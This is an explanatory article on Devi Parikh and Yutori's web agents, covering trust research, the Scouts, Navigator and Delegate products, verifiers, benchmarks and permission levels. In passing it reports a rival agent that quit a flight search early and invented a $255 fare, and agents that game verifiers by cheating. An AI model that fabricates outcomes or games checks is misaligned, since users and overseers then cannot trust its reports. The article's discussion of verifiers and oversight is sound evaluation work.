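# Devi Parikh on personal AI agents, delegation and user trust

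## From research on trust in AI to a company building agents, 2016 to March 2025

Devi Parikh is an AI researcher and the co-chief executive of Yutori, a San Francisco company that builds AI agents for everyday tasks on the web. An AI agent takes a goal, chooses steps and carries them out with tools. Parikh became known for her work on visual question answering (VQA), which means answering free-form questions about an image, such as "What color is the umbrella?" According to *Devi Parikh*, a biography on the TWIML AI podcast's website, she earned her doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2009, taught for three years at Virginia Tech, and in 2016 joined both Georgia Tech and Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab. When she left Meta in March 2024, she was a senior director leading research on generative models that combine text with images and video. She founded Yutori the same year with Abhishek Das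 and Dhruv Batra, both also from Meta.

Parikh's own public record on when people should trust personal AI agents consists of only a few interviews, some texts she signed with her co-founders, and research papers that predate the agents. Much of the other evidence comes from company copy and journalists' paraphrases, which are weaker evidence of what she thinks.

### From chatbot to web agent

The founders' usual example of a simple task is ordering groceries. If someone asks a chatbot for the ingredients for a lasagne for six, delivered the next evening for under $50, it replies with a recipe and a shopping list, and the person then does the shopping.

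A web agent, an AI agent that reads, clicks and types on websites, would do the shopping too. It opens the supermarket's site and reads the page, either from a screenshot or through the document object model (DOM), the browser's structured representation of the page. It types "lasagne sheets" into the search box, compares the results and adds a packet to the basket. After each action it has to read the page again, because its next step depends on what changed and whether the action worked. The ricotta is out of stock, so it must pick a substitute or try another shop. Once the basket is full, it checks the total against the budget, finds a delivery slot, fills in the address and reaches the payment page.

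Batra, Yutori's chief scientist, distinguished agents from chatbots in the same way. In the company's launch press release (Yutori, 2025), he said that what separates them "is an external environment", and that the web is the ultimate digital one. He also argued in Chain of Thought's podcast episode *Most of the Web Will Never Get APIs for AI Agents* that most sites will never offer the special interfaces through which programs exchange data, so agents have to look at pixels and click buttons as people do. Parikh told Reuters that chatbots "are not doing things for you" in a way that saves you work, as reported by Tong (2025) in *Former Meta executives raise $15 million for AI assistant startup*.

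Delegation here means handing over a task together with some of the judgement needed to do it. Even a grocery order takes a fair amount of judgement. When the ricotta is missing, for example, nobody has told the agent whether cottage cheese would do. The order also ends in a payment. Goldman (2025), summarising a conversation with Parikh in *Ex-Meta AI leaders debut an agent that scours the web for you*, gave the example of an agent ordering a restaurant meal. The agent might show which restaurants it searched and which dishes it considered, then offer a few options for the user to review and confirm.

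### Two studies of trust in image models

Well before Yutori, Parikh researched how a person can know when to rely on a machine. Parikh's CV lists grants for characterising the failures of machine perception and for debugging visual recognition with humans in the loop. Two papers from this period report studies of this question with human participants.

Das and Batra, Parikh's later co-founders, also co-wrote the earlier paper, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016). It criticises the image-recognition systems of the day for failing "without warning or explanation", and presents a way to show what in a picture drove a neural network's decision. The method takes the network's score for one category, say "dog", and measures how strongly that score responds to each feature map in the network's last convolutional layer. Each map records where in the image the network detected some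 pattern. Averaging the responses for each map gives its weight. The method then adds up the weighted maps and discards the negative values, which leaves a coarse heat map of the regions that counted in favour of "dog". A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the heat map by a finer pixel-level visualisation to recover detail.

The stated aim was to help users reach "appropriate trust", meaning that they rely on a system when it is right and hold back when it is wrong. If a shopping agent gets eight orders in ten right, a customer who approves all ten trusts it more than a customer who stops the two bad ones, but is worse off. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of how people delegate to AI in question answering, uses the established terms "misuse" for over-reliance on unreliable automation and "disuse" for under-reliance on automation that works. It also cites a systematic review in which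 disuse was more common than misuse, so raising trust is sometimes the right thing to do.

To test their visualisations, Selvaraju and colleagues took two image classifiers, VGG-16 and AlexNet. VGG-16 was the better one, scoring 79.09 on a standard benchmark against AlexNet's 69.20. The researchers used only images that both models had classified correctly, so that nobody could identify the better model from its answers. They then showed 54 online workers an explanation from each model and asked which model seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2. The workers favoured VGG-16 by an average of 1.00 with guided backpropagation, an older visualisation method, and by 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM.

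People could pick the stronger model from explanations alone, but the older method already accounted for most of this ability, and the newer one raised the score by about a quarter of a point. Because every answer in the test was correct, workers never had to decide whether to reject one, a decision that matters for delegation.

The heat maps were more clearly useful to the researchers themselves. They had trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search, and it reached only 82% accuracy on a fresh test set. Grad-CAM showed that the classifier was relying on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the team rebalanced the training pictures, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose to 90%. An expert looking for a fault they can fix is in a different position from a customer deciding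 whether to accept an answer.

Parikh and four Georgia Tech colleagues then gave explanations a harder test. In an early version of the paper, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), they called their goal a "Theory of AI's Mind", by analogy with people's ability to work out what others believe. In the published version, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), they asked whether ordinary people could predict what a VQA model would do, and what would help them.

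The researchers nicknamed the model Vicki. It chose from 1,000 possible answers and had quirks. When asked the color of a soda can, for example, it might give the dominant color in the picture, whether or not there was a can. Each of 280 paid workers saw one question paired with 100 different images, 50 for practice and 50 for the test. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. During practice, some learned after every guess what Vicki had done. Some also saw an explanation: a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), a map of the image regions and words it had attended to, or a Grad-CAM heat map.

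Workers predicted Vicki's behavior more accurately after seeing its answers. Without this feedback, they correctly predicted whether it would succeed or fail 62.66% of the time, little better than the 58.29% they would have scored by always predicting success. Feedback raised their accuracy by 13.09 percentage points. It also raised their accuracy at predicting Vicki's exact answers from 21.27% to 51.11%, after only fifty examples. Workers had learned patterns in Vicki's answers, such as its tendency to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the weather in the picture.

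The explanations made no statistically significant difference, whether Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed them with feedback, without feedback, or only during practice. When the researchers piloted the tasks on themselves, they found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations.

Each worker dealt with one question, so what they learned was narrow, and a study of this size can miss a small benefit. In a side result, a simple program that received all 1,000 of Vicki's answer probabilities could predict its failures 81% of the time, while a program that received only the top five managed 61.43%. The bar chart therefore probably left out most of the useful information, which is a reason to suspect this particular explanation before explanations in general. The 2018 result also does not contradict Grad-CAM, since ranking two models is a different task from predicting one model's next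 mistake.

Later results have mostly been similar to those of the 2018 study. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which AI predictions with explanations helped people no more than predictions alone, and an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

### Leaving Meta

Parikh explains her decision to start a company without mentioning these studies. In a January 2026 Roko's Basilisk interview, *Why The Future Of AI Runs Quietly In The Background*, she gave a personal reason and a technical one. As her role at Meta grew, coordination and management filled her days and took her away from the work itself. Web agents had also come to seem "right at the edge of what was possible". She said the technology could not yet support fully reliable products but was close, and she thought a team with the founders' research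 background could push it further.

She was speaking almost two years after the event, with a product already in use, and her account may make the decision seem clearer than it was. She sounded less sure in a post on X at the time. *The 'Meta AI mafia' brain drain continues* (Goldman, 2024) quotes the post, in which she called herself nervous and asked "who in their right mind walks away from the job I had". By June 2025 she had also told Fortune that large companies find it harder to rethink a product from scratch because their incentives tie them to the products they already have, and that she had seen a lot of this at Meta.

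Das left Meta at the same time and Batra followed a couple of months later. Parikh and Batra are married, Batra had advised Das's doctorate, and the three had long met for weekly dinners where they discussed starting a company around AI agents. Das and Parikh became co-chief executives, according to AI Engineer's *Computer-use models and autonomous AI agents*. The company's name, Yutori, is a Japanese word that its website defines as "the feeling of mental spaciousness".

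### The founders' case in March 2025

Yutori announced its plans on 27 March 2025, along with $15 million of seed funding led by the investment firm Radical Ventures. The fullest statement of those plans from that week is *Reimagining how we interact with the Internet*, a short essay by its three founders, Das, Parikh and Batra, for Radical's newsletter.

Their starting point is attention. They wrote that the web is a great invention that has turned into a landscape of "tabs, forms, and friction", and that the remedy is to help people reclaim their attention rather than cram more into the day. Parikh said the same under her own name in the press release, in almost the same words, so the two texts count as one statement of the view. Yutori's mission text, which is company copy, put it more strongly, saying that people spend much of their online lives on "soul-sucking tasks". None of these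 texts includes a measurement of the time lost. The complaint is believable without one for a task like booking a campsite, but a measurement would help in judging how much time an agent could save.

The founders proposed an AI "chief of staff" for everyone, by analogy with the aide who runs an executive's affairs. Their examples range from groceries and campground reservations to planning a trip for a group of friends across continents, which takes much more judgement. A grocery agent needs to know one household's tastes, while a trip planner has to weigh several people's budgets, dates and flight preferences. The press release added communications, authentication and transactions, which would put the agent in charge of the user's messages, logins and money. In their essay, the founders went furthest, inviting readers to picture a world where "no human has to directly interact with the web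 again".

The founders were equally blunt about how far off this was. They said that agents of the time, built on general-purpose language models, hallucinated, carried errors from one step to the next and could not recover from their mistakes. Tong, reporting on the same launch, was more optimistic and wrote that models had recently become able to carry out long sequences of online actions without human oversight. The founders had an interest in the more pessimistic view, since the shortcomings of existing agents were the reason to fund a new company, and they published no test results to support it.

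The founders wrote that some mistakes are inevitable on a changing, noisy web and that "the key agentic skill is resilience". A simple calculation supports them. Suppose the lasagne order takes twenty steps, the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, and errors are independent of each other. If one uncorrected error spoils the order, the whole order comes out right only about 36% of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). Raising accuracy to 99% a step brings that to 82%. An agent that stays at 95% but notices and repairs half of its errors gets to about 60%. Real errors are messier than this calculation assumes. To make agents resilient, the founders proposed building models, training methods and interfaces together, with heavy use of post-training, which means further training of an existing base model for particular tasks.

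The direct connection between the trust studies and this programme is an inference. Parikh does not make it in the founders' essay or in the January 2026 interview. The nearest thing to a documented link is in the notes to a podcast episode, TWIML AI's *Proactive Agents for the Web with Devi Parikh* (2025), which list Grad-CAM among the resources. The problem had also changed. In 2016 and 2018 she and her co-authors studied how people can tell when to rely on a flawed model, whereas in March 2025 the founders were writing about how to build a less flawed one.

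The older question remains even when the agent improves. Vicki's observers learned its habits because they saw the outcome of every practice guess immediately. Someone who delegates the shopping finds out about the cottage cheese the following evening, and may never find out that the agent overpaid for the mince. Customers therefore learn more slowly from experience and have more reason to want a say before the agent spends their money. The March 2025 texts promise assistants that people can trust with transactions, but contain no rule for when an assistant should stop and ask.

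## Monitoring first: Scouts and the work of making agents reliable, from June 2025

Yutori's first product, Scouts, needed no such rule because it could not buy anything. The company launched it on 10 June 2025. Its agents watch websites and notify the user when something changes. Das told Goldman that he had asked his own Scout to alert him whenever a tennis court in San Francisco's Buena Vista Park came free on a Monday at 7:30 a.m. The agent emails him when it finds an opening, and he books the court himself.

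In Stack Overflow's *AI agents for your digital chores* (2025), Batra called Scouts "agentic search wrapped in a cron job". A cron job is a program that a computer runs at set times. Part of the difficulty is deciding how often to check. A figure that moves with the stock market doesn't need checking at night, and a band's tour dates may need checking only once a day or once a week. At that stage Scouts did not log in to websites, buy things or make reservations.

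Suppose the agent misreads the calendar and announces a free court that somebody has already taken. Das opens the page, sees the mistake and loses a minute. If the agent had acted on the same misreading, he might have paid for the wrong hour, possibly with no refund. In *How Yutori Turned a Deliberately Limited AI Agent Into an 80%+ Retention Product*, a write-up of a podcast interview, Das says that mistakes matter less in monitoring than in tasks that change something, because monitoring only reads. The person who does the booking also checks the agent's work when he looks at the page before paying.

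That check does not catch missed alerts. DBOS, which supplies software that keeps Scouts running, wrote that failing to notify a user "would be a product failure", while notifying them twice would only be annoying. A missed alert about an open court is also hard to detect, because Das would assume that no court had come free.

The founders meant the restriction to be temporary. Batra told Stack Overflow that an agent that finds the slot will next offer to buy it, and he called this "an escalation of trust". The notes to Parikh's February 2026 interview on Product Impact Pod, *Agents Will Disrupt Search & Shopping*, mention a "trust staircase" from alerts to actions.

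### Working in the background

Parikh's own case for Scouts rests more on saving users' attention than on the harm mistakes can do. In her January 2026 interview with Roko's Basilisk, she said she wanted to jot down a task, or say it aloud, and have agents start on it while she got on with her life. They might finish a simple task, and for an ambiguous one, such as planning a trip, they would gather information for her to look at later. She contrasted this with agents that run in a tab of the user's own browser, which work only while the device is on and cannot run dozens at a time.

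Someone using a chatbot reads each answer as it arrives and can object at once, but a Scout works out of sight and its user sees only what it reports, so how it reports matters a good deal. According to Goldman's summary, Parikh thinks the interface should change with the task rather than fit everything into a chat box or a web page. An agent ordering food would present a shortlist to confirm, while the same agent following the news might produce a briefing or a timeline. The system would decide how to present its findings and how the user could redirect it.

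Yutori's *Introducing Scouts* (2025) describes a feature closer to Parikh's earlier research. Users can open a record of each run that shows the agent's to-do list, the pages it visited, the filters it applied and the content it collected. The company likens this to an "audit trail" that helps people build trust. According to Yutori's *What's New* (2026), since November 2025 users have also been able to correct a Scout by replying to its emails, and the system applies the correction to later runs.

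In the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, explanations of what a model had attended to did not help people predict its behavior, but seeing its actual answers did. An audit trail is more promising than a heat map because it lists actions the user can compare with the website. If Das sees in the log that the agent filtered for Tuesdays, he knows what went wrong. But he has to open the log, and he has little reason to when no email has arrived.

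### Parikh's account of reliability

Roko's Basilisk asked Parikh what was hardest about making browser agents reliable. "There isn't one magic solution," she said, and described many small efforts that add up.

One part of making agents reliable is post-training the company's own models. Parikh argued that the base models anyone can build on already have the basic abilities, so a small company should spend its effort on making them dependable at the workflows its users need. Owning the model also lowers the cost of running it, which matters for a service whose agents may work around the clock for months.

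She also described layers of orchestration, which control which tools each model can use. A model with access to every tool at once has to hold all their descriptions and results in its context, the text it can consider at one time. She said its context would "blow up" and its decisions would become unreliable.

Yutori's *Building the proactive, multi-agent architecture powering Scouts* (2025) explains why the company replaced the first design of Scouts. That version was a single agent that did everything from interpreting the request to writing the report. As results from its tools piled up, they overflowed its context and its performance fell. In the later design, an orchestrator splits the request among subagents that each have a few suitable tools and cover one kind of source, such as social media or academic journals. The subagents collect as much as they can, and the orchestrator discards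 what is stale or irrelevant. An average run uses 76 agents and costs 35 cents. The drawback of this design is that information degrades each time one agent passes it to another, and unsupported claims can end up in the final report.

Parikh's other main ingredient was persistence. Browsers time out and crash, and tools fail, so the system retries automatically, switches to another browser provider or tries a different approach. Yutori's post gives an example from a search for discussions of computer-use models. A subagent sent six queries to the social network X, got errors on four, never retried and returned two posts. After Yutori instructed its agents to persist, the subagent got the same error on its first attempt, retried with a reworded query and found nine relevant posts. This is only one example, and the better query also contributed to the result.

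Such unglamorous repairs matter because errors compound across steps, as in the lasagne order. On the same simplified assumptions, an agent that gets each of 20 steps right 98% of the time completes the task about 67% of the time. If retries halve the failures per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. It could then complete a 40-step task about as often as it previously completed a 20-step one.

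Retries work best on temporary failures such as a dropped connection. An agent that misunderstands a calendar will probably misunderstand it again. Retrying is also much safer for a Scout than for an agent that makes purchases. If the browser crashes just after the agent clicks "Place your order", retrying without checking whether the order went through may buy everything twice. Some of the reliability Yutori gained in monitoring therefore does not carry over to purchases without further safeguards.

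Parikh also treated restraint as part of reliability. She said many web agents are impressive demonstrations that few people use every day, and she wanted a product that works consistently "rather than overpromising and disappointing after the first try". She would most like to hand over her taxes, but conceded that this "might take a little while". There is some evidence that the modest promise suited customers, as more than 80% of users were still using Scouts after a month, according to the write-up of Das's interview. That figure is better evidence of usefulness than of accuracy, since a satisfied user may never learn which courts the agent missed.

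### Screenshots or code

Yutori's agents at first relied heavily on screenshots to read web pages. According to TWIML AI's notes on its November 2025 interview with Parikh, she thinks models that work from screenshots handle unfamiliar sites better than models that depend on the DOM, which is more brittle.

Yutori's *The bitter lesson for web agents*, published the same month, illustrates the problem with a question that came through Scouts about whether an online shop had a 25.4 mm cube of osmium, a dense metal, in stock. The page displayed "Sold Out" on the screen, but ChatGPT, working from the text, got the answer wrong. The menu in the page's code listed the sizes without mentioning stock. A separate block of data gave the quantity for that cube as zero, and a script used this number to display "Sold Out".

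A programmer could fix this by having the agent read the raw data that arrives when the page first loads. That doesn't work on the NBA's website, where a game's score arrives a fraction of a second after the initial page. In both cases, the agent can find the answer in a screenshot of the finished page. Code is also long, with the full DOM averaging about 158,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) across 250 pages that Scouts had visited. At around 115 page interactions a day, a single Scout would have to read about 18 million tokens.

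Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, accept much of this diagnosis but draw the opposite conclusion. They point out that screenshots also miss information, such as the options inside a closed drop-down menu. A DOM can exceed a million tokens, and they estimate that a 20-step task could then cost about $40. They want websites to offer an additional interface designed for agents, with the information an agent needs and little else. This interface could also restrict what agents may do and queue them so that their traffic does not slow the site for people. The position paper deliberately includes no prototype.

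Yutori argues that most websites will never build interfaces for agents. In his conference talk *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*, Batra (2026) showed a restaurant whose menu existed only as blurry images and a school district that posted its purchasing records as scans. He expects the biggest sites to build agent interfaces and the other couple of hundred million to stay roughly as they are. On Chain of Thought, he compared the web to a road that self-driving cars must share with human drivers because nobody will pay for separate lanes. The host objected that software is easier to rebuild than roads, especially now that AI can write it. Batra agreed, but said that the remaining resistance comes from human organisations, which coding agents do not fix.

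This forecast is persuasive, even from someone who sells the alternative, but it doesn't address the safety argument of Lù and colleagues. An interface for agents could let them check a court's availability without letting them pay for it. On a page made for people, an agent sees the same "Buy" button as everyone else, so any restriction has to come from the company that runs the agent.

Yutori has since moved part of the way back towards code. Navigator, its family of models for operating browsers, began with n1, which looked at screenshots and clicked, typed and scrolled. *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (May 2026) describes a hybrid that can also read the DOM and write small programs to act on the page. It can fill in several fields of a form at once and then check the result on the screen. In one demonstration, collecting a page's worth of product data took 5 steps instead of 22. By the illustrative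 arithmetic above, at 98% a step, that reduction would raise the chance of success from 64% to 90%. The hybrid still applies some of the earlier lesson. To find out which shoe sizes Nike had in stock, the model wrote a program that checked whether each size was greyed out or crossed out on the page.

### Training Navigator and checking its work

Yutori's *Introducing Navigator* (2025) explains how the company trained n1. Yutori started with Qwen3-VL, an existing model that handles both images and text, and trained it on a large collection of recorded browsing sessions, including failures, to give it a broad knowledge of the web. It then trained the model on a smaller set of clean, successful sessions. Finally, it used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks on simulated and live sites and training strengthened behaviour that earned a reward.

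For each task, the model made 16 attempts, and the training algorithm scored each attempt against the rest of the group. In the simplest version, a success earns 1 and a failure 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 succeed, each success scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training pushes the model strongly towards what the four did. If all 16 succeed or all fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing, so Yutori filters out tasks that are too easy or too hard.

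One example relevant to trust comes from a shopping task. Before reinforcement learning, the model clicked "Place your order" without checking that the fastest delivery option was selected. After reinforcement learning, it checked, found that the option wasn't selected, and chose same-day delivery.

Rewards of this kind require a way to tell success from failure, and an agent's own report is unreliable. When annotators compared models on Scouts tasks, they found that a rival model had stopped its flight search early and invented a $255 fare, which would have looked fine to a customer. Yutori therefore uses verifiers, which test what the agent did to the website. If the task is to check whether a restaurant has a table next Wednesday, for example, a short program reads the selected date and time from the page's DOM and compares them with the request. The DOM is good enough because each verifier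 has to work on only one known site.

Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026), published in August, extends the method to whole desktops. A verifier might query a database, compare two versions of a file or confirm that a calendar invitation exists. Where success is harder to define, a language model grades the work against written criteria. Yutori also runs agents against the verifiers to find bad work that passes, good work that fails, and correct results that an agent reached by cheating. A verifier can still catch only what its makers thought to test. For example, if it checks only that a new invitation exists, it would pass an agent that created the invitation but deleted another one.

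### What the scores mean in daily life

Yutori has published results for n1.5 on websites and for n2 on desktop computers.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 tasks on 136 popular live websites | n1.5 | 97.3% |
| Navi-Bench v2 | Everyday consumer tasks, such as finding flights, restaurant tables, homes and clothes | n1.5 | 88.0% |
| Westworld | High-stakes actions on simulated shopping and travel sites | n1.5 | 93.0% |
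| OSWorld 2.0 | Long, complex workflows on a computer | n2 | 65.2% (partial score) |
| OSWorld-Verified | Open-ended tasks in desktop and web applications | n2 | 85.3% |
| MyPCBench | Tasks that draw on a user's own apps, accounts and history | n2 | 82.6% |
| MacAgentBench | Tasks across 25 Mac applications | n2 | 83.1% |
| WeaveBench | Tasks that mix on-screen clicking with typed commands and code | n2 | 70.3% |

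The OSWorld 2.0 score includes credit for partly completed work, so it is not the share of tasks that n2 finished. The Online-Mind2Web result has the firmest backing. Yutori measured 94.5% itself, then the benchmark's creators at Ohio State University and a data company, Careerflow, had three people review the work independently. After a final check by hand, the creators raised the score to 97.3%, or 8 failures in 300 tasks.

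Someone who gave an agent ten tasks a day would see a failure about every four days at a 97.3% success rate, and more than one a day at 88%. The four-day figure is approximate because it is based on only 300 tasks, so chance alone could put the true interval anywhere from two days to a week.

Agents may well perform differently in ordinary use than on the benchmark. Online-Mind2Web covers popular websites, while Yutori's argument for its approach is based on obscure ones. Benchmark leads can also shrink in practice. In November 2025 Navigator scored 78.7% on Online-Mind2Web against 55.0% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5, but when annotators compared the two on real Scouts tasks, they preferred Navigator's results only 53.4% of the time. Batra attributed n1.5's accuracy lead over larger models to statistical noise and instead stressed its lower cost, about 80 cents a task against $2.30. That is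 a considerable advantage for an agent that has to keep checking a page.

Westworld is the closest guide to how reliably an agent would handle purchases. At its 93% success rate, a household that delegated two purchases a week would have one go wrong about every seven weeks, either because the order never went through or because it was for the wrong thing.

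## Letting the agent act: Delegate and permission levels, from April 2026

In February 2026 Parikh discussed the move from alerts to purchases on Product Impact Pod. The episode notes describe a future in which agents buy and book with "explicit confirmations, hard guardrails" and the "trust staircase" to prevent surprises. The notes do not attribute "trust staircase" to Parikh, and it may be the podcast's own phrase. Batra had already spoken of climbing the "staircase of trust" in a CPO Club interview from around October 2025, *Are We Overpromising and Under Delivering on AI*.

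Batra's staircase starts with something useful that needs no login or credit card. He thought it "extremely risky" for an app to demand a new user's calendar and inbox before showing what it can do.

Yutori moved from alerts to actions on 1 April 2026 with Yutori Local, a desktop app that lets users log their agents in to any website. "Book, buy, reserve, reply," Yutori wrote in the announcement. On 23 April it followed with Delegate, a personal agent that takes on whole tasks. Users begin by connecting apps such as Gmail, Slack and Notion, so someone who hasn't used Scouts starts several steps up Batra's staircase, giving Delegate access to their inbox before seeing any results.

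### Parikh's brain dump

Parikh demonstrated Delegate to a reporter for SiliconANGLE's *Yutori launches Delegate to turn AI agents into proactive web workers* (2026). She sometimes "brain dumps" her whole daily routine into it, including personal thoughts. Delegate turned the brain dump into a list of tasks and sorted them. It could handle some at once by putting them on her calendar, needed more access for others, and would research the rest or pass them to additional agents. It could not complete everything on the list.

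The sorting already takes judgement. If Parikh mentions her mother's birthday, Delegate has to decide whether she wants a reminder, gift ideas or a present sent by post, and it could choose the wrong task even if it carries that task out without mistakes.

Parikh told the reporter that agents should handle many chores at once, out of sight, and "draw our attention only when they need something from us". This is the closest she comes in the interview to a rule for when an agent should ask. It works well when an agent detects that it is stuck. In a comment on Chris Messina's Product Hunt listing, *Yutori Delegate*, Das said that when the agent gets stuck, it reports what it tried, what the problem seems to be and what it needs. But an agent that has confidently picked the wrong film would not ask under this rule. To catch that mistake, somebody has to decide in advance which actions require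 a person's consent, however confident the agent is.

### The controls

Users make that decision mainly through the permission level, their setting for what Delegate may do without asking. SiliconANGLE summarises three options: Delegate can plan but take no action without permission, take certain limited actions, or take a wider range of actions. Yutori's *Letting your team delegate to AI*, a page for IT administrators, describes one setting, "Proactive mode", in more detail. Delegate acts alone when it is confident and the action is low-risk. Otherwise it drafts the action and asks for approval.

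Such settings are common. Smashing Magazine's *Designing For Agentic AI* (2026) recommends an "Autonomy Dial" that lets users gradually give an agent more authority. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a company can build a very capable agent that still asks before every step.

Access to connected apps is read-only by default, so Delegate can initially read an email about a film but not answer it. Users can revoke this access at any time. The connections use OAuth, a standard that lets people give a program limited access to an account without sharing their password. The read-only default offers less protection on a cinema's website, because the agent works in a browser where the user is already logged in and few shops offer read-only logins.

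Das told SiliconANGLE that Yutori Local is a desktop app so that "credentials never leave someone's device". According to Yutori's *Privacy Policy* (2026), the app keeps the user's login state on their own computer and reuses it for later tasks on the same site, but Yutori may send the contents of pages to its servers to complete a task. If Delegate logs in to a patient portal to move an appointment, the password stays on the device, but test results on the page may be sent to Yutori. Keeping the password on the device also doesn't protect the user from the agent's bad judgement, since an agent with an open session can buy the wrong ticket without seeing the password.

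Yutori also advertises an outside security audit, but it claims SOC 2 Type II certification in its announcement of Delegate and Type I on its administrators' page and in its privacy policy. A Type I audit examines the design of a company's controls on a particular date, while Type II also examines whether they worked over a period. Either would offer some reassurance about data handling, but not about whether the agent buys the right thing.

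Finally, users can watch Delegate move through pages, fill in forms and click, either live or afterwards, and can read a log of each action with its time, app and scope. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes auditing an agent afterwards, monitoring it live, and steering it beforehand through its task, constraints and permissions. It concludes that all three are necessary and that each has limits. Delegate offers some of each, but auditing and monitoring fit badly with background work. Watching Delegate work takes the attention that Parikh wants to save, and users who check the log afterwards find out about the wrong ticket only after paying for it. Users therefore have to rely mainly on the permission level they set beforehand.

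### A cinema ticket at three permission levels

According to SiliconANGLE, Delegate can buy matinée tickets. Suppose a user asks for a nonrefundable $40 ticket to a special Saturday matinée, and Delegate confuses it with Sunday's showing. SiliconANGLE doesn't list which actions the middle permission level allows, so these details are one plausible reading.

With permission only to plan, Delegate looks up the showings and proposes a cinema, a time, a seat and a price. The user sees that the plan has the wrong day, "Sunday", and corrects it before Delegate acts. But an approved plan can go out of date before the agent carries it out. If somebody else takes the seat, the agent has to make a new choice, which the user hasn't approved. *DoubleAgents* (2025), a research system that arranges seminars by email, deals with this by planning again as replies come in. The organiser approves each proposed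 action or asks for another, and the system refers a reply to the organiser if its policies don't cover it.

With permission for limited actions, Delegate might choose the seat, fill in the user's details and stop at the payment page. This is a better moment to ask, because the user sees the actual basket with the final price and can check it quickly. Batra told CPO Club that finding a 6:30 p.m. restaurant table takes many clicks, but a screenshot is enough to check that the agent found one. But many booking sites hold a seat for only a few minutes, so if the user is in a meeting, the agent may lose it while waiting for an answer.

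At the widest level, Delegate might pay without asking and send the receipt. The user would then discover the mistake on the receipt or at the cinema door. Yutori promises on the product's sales page, *Why cowork when you can delegate?*, that Delegate "always asks before acting on anything sensitive", but doesn't define "sensitive". Whether Delegate could buy this ticket without asking therefore depends on whether a $40 payment counts. If it does, the widest level stops at the same payment page as the middle one.

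### Trust and micromanagement

The same page argues against having the agent check with the user. It says "To delegate is to trust" and calls telling an AI when to start, when to stop and what to do next "micromanaging". The April announcement included the promise "no babysitting needed". Das wrote on Product Hunt that delegation calls for "a different kind of giving up control" from steering a chatbot at every turn, and acknowledged that it takes some getting used to. All of this is company copy or Das's own writing rather than Parikh's, though it agrees with her remark about attention.

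Yutori's examples are more cautious than its slogans. The sales page lists nine sample tasks, all office work for people such as founders, salespeople and investors. Five involve writing to other people, and all five ask Delegate for drafts. The only one that explicitly tells it to send emails to clients says to "send the ones I approve". None of the nine involves buying anything, unlike the grocery and campsite examples in the founders' 2025 essay.

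People can trust an assistant and still want to be asked about some decisions. An executive may let an assistant run the diary for years and still expect to see a contract before it goes out. A usable product needs a clear boundary between what the agent does alone and what it asks about first. Yutori's copy doesn't define one, so a customer who is sick of prompts and a customer who is afraid of mistakes can both believe that Delegate suits them.

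### When asking is worth the interruption

Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, proposed a way to find one in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His test case was LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. It estimated the probability that the user wanted help with a message, then compared the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. It did nothing when the probability was low, asked when it was in between, and acted when it was high.

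A simplified version for Delegate needs three quantities: the chance *p* that an action is wrong, the loss *L* if it is, and the cost *c* of interrupting the user. Acting without asking costs *p* × *L* on average. Asking costs *c*, assuming that the user reads the request and catches any mistake. So the agent should act when

*p* × *L* < *c*

and ask otherwise. Suppose the agent is wrong 3% of the time and an interruption costs the user 50 cents' worth of attention. A mistake that would waste $1 has an expected cost of 3 cents, so the agent should go ahead. For the $40 ticket the expected cost is $1.20, so it should ask. The dividing line is 50 cents divided by 3%, or about $17.

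This would let Yutori keep both of its promises. Delegate would handle most small matters without asking and check with the user on the few where a question is worth more than the attention it takes. The rule also gives a reason to improve approval requests. If a clear screenshot of the basket cuts the cost of an interruption to 10 cents, the dividing line falls to about $3.30, and the agent should ask more often.

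Yutori has not published a formula like this, and its description of Proactive mode differs from it in one respect. Delegate asks the user when either the action is higher-risk or its confidence is low, whereas under Horvitz's approach the two can offset each other. If Delegate has a 30% chance of filing a note in the wrong folder, and fixing the mistake would take $1 worth of the user's time, the expected loss is 30 cents and the agent should just file it. Proactive mode, as Yutori describes it, would probably ask. That makes it safer, but also a little closer to the micromanaging that Yutori criticizes on the sales page.

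### Where the calculation breaks down

The error rate is hard to know. The break-even rate for the $40 ticket is 1.25%, so the agent should buy at 1%, where the expected loss is 40 cents, and ask at 3%. To be 95% confident that an agent's error rate was below 1.25%, a household would need to see about 240 purchases in a row without a mistake, which would take more than two years at two purchases a week. Yutori could gather evidence much faster by pooling all its customers' purchases, but the average would be a poor guide to the error rate on one small cinema's unusual booking page. Navigator n1.5's published 93% success rate doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from simulated shopping and travel sites.

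Users also cannot rely on their instincts about people to judge an agent. Batra calls AI's abilities "jagged", meaning that a system can solve very hard problems and then fail at something trivial. His example was chatbots that can answer olympiad mathematics questions but still say that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. A customer who has watched Delegate plan a complicated trip may reasonably but wrongly conclude that it won't confuse Saturday with Sunday.

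Losses are also hard to price, especially in the office work that Yutori now emphasises. In one of its sample tasks, Delegate picks out the most troubled company in an investor's portfolio and drafts a casual note to its founder. Nobody can put an exact figure on the harm if the note reveals that the investor is losing faith. But at a 3% error rate, the rule only requires the investor to judge whether the harm would exceed $17, and it obviously would.

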